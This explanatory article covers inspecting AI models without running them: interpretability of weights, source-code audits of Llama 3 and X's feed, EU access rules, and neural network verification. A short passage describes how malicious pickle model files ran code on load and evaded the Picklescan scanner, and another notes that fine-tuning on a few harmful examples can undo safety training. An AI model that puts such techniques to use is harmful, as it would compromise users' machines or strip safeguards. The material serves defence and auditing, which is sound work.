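# Inspecting an AI system's code and weights without running it

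## What does it mean to inspect a model without running it?

A trained neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the program does its task well. Static inspection means studying a network's code and weights without passing any input through it. Dynamic inspection means running the network on inputs and recording or altering what happens inside.

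A network's files determine its response to every possible input, apart from the random draw that most chat software uses to pick each word. In principle, someone with unlimited patience could therefore work out all of those responses by static inspection, while running the network shows only its responses to the inputs someone tried. In practice, though, researchers have learned most of what they know about large networks by running them, because the weights are so hard to read.

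### What the files hold

A language model normally comes as three pieces. The architecture code lists the operations to perform, such as multiplying by a matrix or adding a vector, in order. It is often only a few hundred lines long. The weight file contains the numbers that fill the matrices, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary.

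None of these files contain activations, which are the numbers a network computes during a forward pass, or one run from input to output. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example with a single unit, the building block of a network. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, in this case the sigmoid. With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) gives a total of 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of 0.70. A different input would change the activation but not the weights or the bias, which people usually count among the weights.

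The simplest nonlinear function in common use is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Layers need a nonlinear function between them because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one.

### Weights as a compiled binary

Software engineers have long divided their tools in the same way, by whether they run the program. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, describe static analysis as independent of program execution. A static tool examines the code as written to check, among other things, whether any input would make the program fail. Dynamic analysis runs the program on test cases and examines the outputs.

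Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, describes the trade-off as one between soundness and precision. A static analysis is normally sound, meaning its results hold for every input, but they can be vague. For a function that returns the absolute value of its argument, a static tool might establish only that the result is never negative, or only that it is a number. A dynamic analysis is exact about the runs it covered but guarantees nothing about other runs. Ernst warns that if the tests are badly chosen, the findings may describe the test suite rather than the program.

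This kind of inspection is easiest with source code, but a weight file is much more like a compiled binary, the machine-level file that a computer executes. Black and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can examine a binary as thoroughly or efficiently as human-readable source. Their guidelines don't cover neural networks, which they leave to specialised testing.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, develops this comparison in detail. The weights correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor or virtual machine that executes it, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron (one unit in a layer), or a direction in the space of activations, corresponds to a variable. Olah also uses the analogy to explain why reading weights might work. A network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to map its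 behaviour case by case. The same is true of an operating system, but engineers still come to understand one because its code, like a network's weights, is a finite description of what happens across all the cases.

The comparison with software reverse engineering is weaker because models are much larger than programs. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda says the program files that reverse engineers work on range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes. Even at that size, reverse engineers try to understand as much as possible while translating as few instructions as possible. A model with a hundred billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of a large program file.

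The deeper problem is probably that a neural network has no original source code to recover. People who reverse engineer a binary know that a readable version existed, because someone wrote source code with meaningful variable names, which the compiler discarded. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. People who reverse engineer networks are therefore betting that a readable version can exist.

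### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a form suited to reading their weights.

The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the text in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. (Designs differ in how they bring in word order.) This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own stream vector, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

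Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the stream vector x at each position the head computes a query W_Q·x, a key W_K·x and a value W_V·x, often only 64 or 128 numbers long. Then, for a given position:

1. The head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)
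2. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. The head averages the values according to those shares, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream.

So W_Q and W_K settle where a head looks, and W_V and W_O settle what it writes.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies ReLU or a similar function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Its middle part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax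 turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the stream vector before it enters a layer. Most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the scaling factor depends on the input, so it isn't stored in any file.

Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication. Apart from normalisation, every read from the residual stream and every write to it is linear. The nonlinear steps are the softmax in each attention head, the function in the middle of each MLP, and the normalisation. Static methods for transformers mostly rely on this structure.

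### Features, circuits and the usual tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers in the field talk mostly about features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car in a picture, that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to find. Counting any function of the input would make an arbitrary mixture such as "car and cat" a feature, while counting only properties that people can name would leave out everything a network represents that people have no concept for. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable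 computation.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in 2020, the first of which set out to understand neurons in terms of their weights. Many researchers have since used the term for any study of a model's internals. The paper also describes a strict usage, in which an explanation has to identify causal mechanisms. Researchers generally establish these by changing something inside the network and watching the effect, which requires running the model. Common tools such as ablation (removing or zeroing a part of the network to see what changes) and probes (small classifiers trained on recorded activations) also require running it.

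A weight describes how one activation affects another, so, as Olah argues, a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the two activations stand for. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) says that "looking at weights in a vacuum isn't very interesting." The simplest way to find out what an activation stands for is to run the model and see when that activation is large. Even then, the answer is often unclear, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

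### A network small enough to read

With a tiny network all of this is easy to see. Exclusive-or is the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single unit with a simple on/off threshold can compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Jurafsky and Martin show a two-layer solution, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and co-authors:

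h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

(Their version passes y through one more ReLU, which makes no difference on 0/1 inputs.)

We can work out what the network computes by reading its weights instead of running it on the four possible inputs. Both hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and 1, so the output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. When s is below 0, both units are zero and so is y. Between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active, and y = s. Above 1, both are active, and y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. The output therefore rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls back to 0 at s = 2. Two bits can only sum to 0, 1 or 2, which gives outputs of 0, 1 and 0, so the network computes exclusive-or.

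Reading the weights took no forward pass, and it showed more than the four test cases would have. An input of (0.25, 0.25) gives 0.5, and an input of (2, 1) gives −1. A tester who tried only bits would see neither result. But nothing in the weights shows that the inputs *are* bits. If x₁ and x₂ were the brightness of two pixels, the same weights would detect total brightness near 1, and calling that exclusive-or would make no sense. We knew the inputs were bits from outside the file, which is a small example of Olah's point about activations.

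### Same function, different numbers

Now swap the two hidden units, so that the one with the bias of −1 comes first and the output weights read (−2, 1) instead of (1, −2). The file has changed and the function has not. Or triple the incoming weights of h₁ and divide its outgoing weight by three:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂)

y = ⅓·h₁ − 2·h₂

Since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), the two changes cancel for every input, as they would with any positive factor. (Scaling h₂ would also require scaling its bias.) Computers round one third, so the outputs might differ in the last digit. With a factor of two, they would normally match exactly.

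*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, which it calls parameter space symmetries. Which ones a network has depends on its nonlinear function. Reordering works whenever all the neurons in a layer use the same function. Rescaling requires a function like ReLU. With tanh, an S-shaped function, one can only flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent scaling factors for a ReLU layer with d neurons. A layer of 100 neurons, tiny by current standards, has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings.

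Reordering and rescaling may not be the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), some settings of the weights probably allow other such changes, while a substantial set of settings allows none, and nobody had a general rule for telling which is which. The paper also cites an earlier proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

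The weights of an attention head can vary even more freely without changing what the head computes. Zhao and colleagues show that W_Q can be transformed by any invertible matrix if W_K is given the opposite change. When queries and keys are 64 numbers long, that matrix has 4,096 entries to choose freely for every head, though some ways of encoding word order act between the query and the key and restrict the choice. The product of W_Q and W_K stays fixed, as does the product of W_V and W_O. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement on just one of these four matrices describes the chosen coordinates and not the head. The residual stream has a similar freedom. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

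So an unusually large weight may mean nothing on its own. In the exclusive-or network, the incoming weight of h₁ can be 1, 3 or a million, but the product of its incoming and outgoing weights is 1 in every version. A static method has to look for quantities like this product, which stay the same across versions. Two files can also hold the same model with almost no numbers in common, which matters to anyone trying to recognise a model by comparing files.

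### How much access, and where running begins

People who say they analysed a model "from the weights" can mean quite different things, depending on what else they had.

| Access | What the inspector has | What it allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The architecture code and the numbers | Working out the tent in the exclusive-or network; finding that token 5,021 has a strong link to token 817 |
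| Weights with embeddings and vocabulary | Also the text that each embedding vector stands for | Finding that the two tokens are "Barack" and "Obama" |
| Weights with statistics from earlier runs | Also averages of activations, or the inputs that excite each neuron most | Giving names to neurons in the middle of the network |
| Full running | Also the ability to try any input | Recording activations; ablation |

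The vocabulary is a small file, but it helps a lot because it gives known meanings to both ends of the network. Elhage and colleagues use "Barack" and "Obama" to illustrate the kind of link that the embedding and unembedding matrices encode together. Neurons in the middle don't come with known meanings. Voss and colleagues, working on the image classifier InceptionV1, label them with feature visualisation, which generates an image to excite a given neuron strongly. They can then read the weights between labelled neurons and find, for example, that a car neuron's weights favour windows above wheels. Reading the weights doesn't require running the model, but producing the labels took many runs.

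The line between inspecting a model and running it is debatable. Multiplying one token's embedding vector by the W_V matrix of a first-layer head uses only numbers from the weight file, but the model does the same calculation on that token during a forward pass, apart from normalisation and word order. The overlap is complete in the simplest model that Elhage and colleagues consider, a "zero-layer" transformer that embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The entire model is the matrix product T = W_U·W_E, so multiplying these two matrices gives the logits for every input the model can take.

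The line between inspecting and running is also blurred for ordinary software. In a 2018 lecture, Ernst describes static analysis as, among other things, "running" a program over an abstract state, where a variable might hold "some prime number" instead of 7. In an earlier paper, Ernst calls static and dynamic analysis duals: a dynamic analysis would be sound if it covered every input, and a static analysis would be exact if it kept track of every detail. NASA's *An Introduction to Dynamic Analysis* counts simulation as dynamic, so by its definition, working out exclusive-or for the input (0, 1) with pencil and paper counts as a run.

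Expanded weights, a technique used by Voss and colleagues, are harder to classify. To see how a neuron depends on another several layers back, they multiply the weight matrices in between and ignore the nonlinear steps. In practice they get this product by computing gradients (rates of change of one quantity with respect to another) through a copy of the model in which linear operations replace the nonlinear ones. This involves running an altered model, though the result is mathematically a matrix product. Ignoring the nonlinear steps can also give misleading results. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond equally to a change from fine to coarse texture and to the reverse. In the expanded weights the two cases cancel, so neurons that strongly influence these detectors appear to have no connection to them.

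The line between static inspection and running the model probably belongs at the nonlinear steps. Multiplying weight matrices together, embeddings included, gives results that do not depend on the rest of the text, so it seems fair to call that static. Once someone passes a particular input through a softmax or a ReLU, the result is specific to that input, and the model has run. The analysis of the tent is static by this rule, because it worked through the ReLUs for all inputs at once.

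### Facts, proofs and explanations

Inspectors also have different goals. Some want to learn a fact about a model: how many layers it has, whether it descends from another model, or whether someone has tampered with it. Others want to prove a property, which is a statement that holds for every input in some range. Still others want to explain how the network arrives at its answers. All three are possible with the exclusive-or network. One fact is that a hidden unit has a bias of −1. The tent proves the property that inputs between 0 and 1 always give an output between 0 and 1. The explanation is that h₁ counts the ones and h₂ is active only when there are two, in which case the output layer subtracts the whole count.

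With larger networks, success at finding facts, proving claims or explaining how the model works is weak evidence of success at the other two. Running the small network on all four pairs of bits proves that it computes exclusive-or but doesn't explain how. A detector that flags tampered models from some statistic of their weights could be right nine times out of ten. That would make it useful for finding facts, but it wouldn't prove whether any single model had been tampered with, and its user may not know what the tampering does. It is also common to explain how a system works without proving the explanation. Nanda's notes describe software reverse engineers as making educated guesses, testing them, and regarding full rigour as a waste of time.

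Explanations also vary in completeness. Language models can correctly continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA, and the standard explanation is that they use induction heads, which are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers with a stricter standard would not accept this as an explanation without the complete causal path from input to output, including how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting B.

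## What can be learned from the source code alone?

People write an AI system's source code, so it is much easier to read than the weights. The code contains the instructions for building, training and running a model, but nothing that the model learned.

For example, Meta's transformer code for Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, is only about 300 lines of Python. A short settings file gives the dimensions of the smallest version, including 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A reader can calculate from these dimensions that the model has about 8 billion weights, but cannot learn from the code what those weights do. Roughly 7 billion of them are in the layers, and the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

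Meta published a base version of the model, which continues text, and a chat version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both run on the same code. That code would also run a harmful copy, or an untrained copy whose weights are random numbers and whose output is gibberish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning (further training) on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Such fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture code.

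The code is enough to prove a few things about every model it could run. For example, Llama 3's attention code includes a mask that stops each position from using information from later ones, so a later word can't change the scores the model computes at an earlier position, whatever the weights are.

### The code around the model

A product such as a chatbot contains far more code around the model than the model itself needs. The inference loop runs the model, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until a stopping point. Its code shows how much randomness goes into each pick. The training script shows which data files the developers loaded and what objective they trained the model to meet, though not how well the model met it. Prompts contain instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Tool definitions list what the model can do besides writing, such as searching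 the web or running commands, and the code that handles them shows whether a person has to approve each action.

Reading the code probably helps most with filters and routing rules. A filter may block a request before the model receives it, and a router may send some requests to a cheaper model without telling the user. A tester who can only send queries can't easily tell which component produced a refusal. Casper and colleagues also argue that without internal access, auditors can't study input and output filters separately from the model. A rule that applies to one customer, or only after a certain date, might never show up in testing, but someone reading the code can see it as an "if" statement.

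### Programs hidden in model files

A weight file should contain only numbers, but some file formats can also carry programs. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, has long saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer when someone loads it, before the model runs.

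Scanners such as Picklescan and Fickling read a pickle file's instructions without carrying them out and flag calls to dangerous functions, but they can miss malicious files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that Picklescan had not flagged. The attackers used an unusual compression format and put their instructions at the start of a file that was broken further on. Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so the attack ran before Python reached the broken part.

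A simpler defence is to store the weights in a format that cannot hold executable instructions. Hugging Face's safetensors format has a header listing the name and shape of each matrix, followed by the raw numbers. Recent versions of PyTorch also block calls to arbitrary functions by default when loading a pickle file. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

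### What Twitter's 2023 release showed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published its recommendation code several times, and outsiders have examined each release. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, analysed the first, from March 31, 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard design. Trained models predict how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each tweet. A formula multiplies each probability by a coefficient the company chose and adds up the results, and tweets with higher totals rank higher.

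Twitter withheld the trained models and the user data because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside the company could work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. The code also lacked the coefficients, which Twitter changes often and stores elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately. Twitter also left out most of the training code for the models that detect rule-breaking tweets.

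Readers still learned from Twitter's code that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by a factor of two to four. Narayanan warns against concluding that these tweets reached two to four times as many people, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see, and only Twitter could measure that. Reading the code also ended a rumour that it contained a rule demoting tweets about Ukraine. A researcher at New York University found that the lines people had taken for such a rule concerned Twitter's live audio rooms, as NYU's CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* explains.

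Narayanan argues that for systems like this the data matter much more than the code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data.

### The transformer version

In January 2026 X published a new system that uses a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1 for ranking. This time X left out the coefficients "for security reasons", and it also left out the trained model and any information about its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the new design was more opaque than the old one because more of the decisions now happened inside neural networks. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, had the code to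 run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

A May update to the public code for X's "For You" feed added a small trained model with two layers and code for inserting advertisements and classifying posts. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found a step that guesses the user's gender and attaches the guess, with a confidence score, to the request for a feed. The code didn't show what X used the guess for. The code also relied in 18 places on a shared module that wasn't in the release, so the part that assembles the feed would not compile.

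X (2026) describes a mask in the May release, much like Llama 3's, that lets the posts competing for a place in the feed attend to information about the user but not to each other. A post's score therefore can't depend on which other posts the model is scoring alongside it. If the live system uses the same mask, this holds for the secret production weights as well.

The largest release, on August 13, 2026, made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the coefficients, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Readers found many hand-written rules around the transformer, which X had said replaced "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes a filter for coordinated reply spam that skips threads started by anyone with fewer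 than 1,000 followers. The filter also exempts replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections and a rule that cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter.

Comparing releases can reveal policy changes. In 2023 Narayanan noticed that the formula seemed not to count how long a user would pause on a tweet. He approved, because rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 points for each second the model predicts the user will spend on a post.

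### The myth of the 468 likes

The August coefficients also produced a widely shared mistake. A like has a coefficient of 0.5 and a report has −234, so people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, the formula doesn't count likes or reports. It uses the model's predictions about one particular viewer:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) − 234 × P(report) + …

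Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post, a 1% chance that they will reply and a 0.01% chance that they will report it. These predictions add 0.05, 0.05 and −0.023 to the post's score, for a total of about 0.077. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.05% instead, the total would be about −0.017, and with no other terms the post would rank below every post with a positive score. The formula is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the model's weights and the viewer's history.

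Outsiders can't calculate these predictions for the live system. The production model is larger than the small one X released, and X hasn't said by how much. X has also withheld the prompts for its spam classifier, saying spammers could use them to avoid detection. People can therefore use the August release to check many of X's rules, but not to work out why a given post appeared in someone's feed.

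### Checking that published code is the code that runs

All of this assumes that X runs the code it published. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that nobody outside the company can confirm this without the production weights. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the code matches the live system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

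Before X's releases, Kroll, Huey and colleagues had discussed the problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article on automated decisions. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

Source code alone may not be enough to assess a system, because even experts miss errors in code they can read, and no general method can determine from a program's text how it will behave. Disclosing the code also doesn't prove that an organisation used it for any particular decision. For example, the United States holds a lottery for some immigrant visas. Publishing the lottery program wouldn't help a losing applicant much, because running it again with new random numbers would pick different winners.

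Disclosing source code may not be necessary, because cryptography offers another way to check how an organisation makes its decisions. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from its program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but the organisation can't later pass off a different program as the one it committed to. With each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program produced this result from this person's data without revealing the program or the data. A court could still order the organisation to hand over the program and check it against the commitment.

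In principle, the same approach would work for a file of weights. It would show that a company had applied one fixed model to everyone, but someone would still have to test or inspect the model to find out whether it was any good.

### When European authorities can demand source code

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, source code is close to a last resort. National authorities check "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. *Article 74*, paragraph 12, gives these authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their work.

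Paragraph 13 sets stricter rules for source code. An authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights.

The requirements that paragraph 13 refers to don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, an authority would probably struggle to meet the first condition.

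X's feed comes under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Onyx Digital Intelligence interprets the act's transparency rules as requiring X to explain the main parameters of its recommendations in plain language, but not requiring it to publish prompts, weights or code.

### What auditors gain from the weights

While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this view some support by arguing that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the answers are concrete evidence of how that system behaves.

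Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated. They accept that queries are useful, but no finite number of queries can rule out a failure, so they want auditors to have both the weights and "outside-the-box" access, meaning source code, training data and documentation. In their account, code mostly makes other tests easier. For example, fine-tuning a model can depend on settings that took the developer weeks or months to find, and an auditor with the developer's code doesn't have to start from scratch.

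Access to weights lets auditors do more. They can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is usually far more efficient than guessing. They can fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities resurface. They can also examine what information its internal activations contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against pandering than a set of harmless-looking answers. It isn't conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed.

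These methods all need the weights, but they also involve running the model. Casper and colleagues think a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that certain failures don't exist. They cite detailed studies of networks doing simple tasks, but describe extending this work to large models as an open challenge.

Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model. Remote access needs careful design, because an auditor who receives certain measurements, such as the products of weights and activations, may be able to reconstruct the weights.

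## What can be proved about a network from its weights?

Some writers argue that this kind of analysis is mathematically impossible, usually citing Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem concerns what a program computes, such as whether it prints "yes" for at least one input, rather than how its code looks, such as whether it is 300 lines long. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

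The proof builds on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short version that goes roughly as follows. Suppose someone had a procedure for determining whether a program prints "yes" for some input. To learn whether program A stops on input w, they could write a program B that ignores its own input, silently runs A on w, and prints "yes" if A stops. B prints "yes" exactly when A stops, so the procedure would do what Turing proved impossible.

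Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs. Answering an earlier argument of this type, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has traits such as being moral or contained.

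### Why the theorem doesn't cover a single forward pass

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs, including ones that never stop. A forward pass of a fixed-size network always stops, after a number of steps calculable from the architecture. The number of possible inputs is also finite. The first Llama 3 models accept up to 8,192 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, so the number of possible inputs has more than 41,000 digits. In principle, someone could answer any question about a model's outputs by running it on every input, so all such questions are decidable.

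Questions about a network's behaviour can become undecidable again when its computation has no limit. A chatbot's inference loop, for instance, could in principle run forever. If the model uses only a fixed number of recent tokens and always picks the likeliest next one, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, so its behaviour is still decidable. But a model that can write unlimited notes and read them back may be able to imitate any program, and deciding whether it will ever produce a certain sentence can then be as hard as Turing's problem. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for machines built from recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves. Melo and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to halt after finitely many steps. A fixed cap on steps and memory would make the questions decidable again,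 though answering them would take no less computation.

### The real obstacle is cost

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines whether any input within given limits causes a network with ReLUs to produce an output within given limits. It proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause:

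clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This gives 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of its n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all. A fast way to tell whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The proof also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5. The extra component that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose allows 0.5, but it is easy to fix. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) has the same tent shape as the exclusive-or network, and between 0 and 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. Requiring it to be zero therefore leaves only those two values, which stand for false and true.

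Proofs can take a lot of computation because of the ReLUs, each of which is either active or inactive (giving zero). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can solve the problem quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues worked on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

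Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of these cases by putting off the choice between active and inactive. It looks for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have impossible values, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into both cases only when repairs keep failing. It proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

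### Interval bounds on the exclusive-or network

Most current verifiers save work by calculating with whole sets of values at once, a technique known as abstract interpretation. The simplest kind of set is an interval. For the exclusive-or network from the first section, with both inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) also lies in [0, 2].
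2. Subtracting 1 gives [−1, 1], and the ReLU removes the negative part, so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
3. The output is y = h₁ − 2·h₂. Its lowest conceivable value is 0 − 2 = −2 and its highest is 2 − 0 = 2, so y lies in [−2, 2].

This proves that y never leaves [−2, 2], but the bound is loose, since the true range is [0, 1]. An output of −2 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the inputs would have to add up to 0 and 2 at the same time. Computing a separate interval for each unit discards the connection between them, and in a deep network the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer.

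Tighter methods keep track of the connection, for example by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Since s is never negative, h₁ is simply s. For every s between 0 and 2, h₂ is at most s/2, so y is at least s − 2·(s/2) = 0, which is the true minimum. For the maximum we need a line that stays below h₂, and any line a·(s − 1) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ s and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 2 − s, so either way y could be as high as 2. A slope of ½ gives y ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1, which is the true maximum.

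In larger networks, even the best lines leave a gap. Verifiers then divide the problem, either by cutting the input region into smaller pieces or by treating the active and inactive states of a ReLU separately. They calculate new bounds for each piece, discard the pieces where the bounds prove the property, and keep splitting the rest. Computer scientists call this branch and bound. In the worst case it still has to check an exponential number of combinations, but good bounds can eliminate huge numbers of them at once.

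### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with line bounds whose slopes it optimises. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its team wrote it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

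| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | No change of label when pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Two classifiers for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

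ACAS Xu shows how much the methods have improved. Some of the original problems took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

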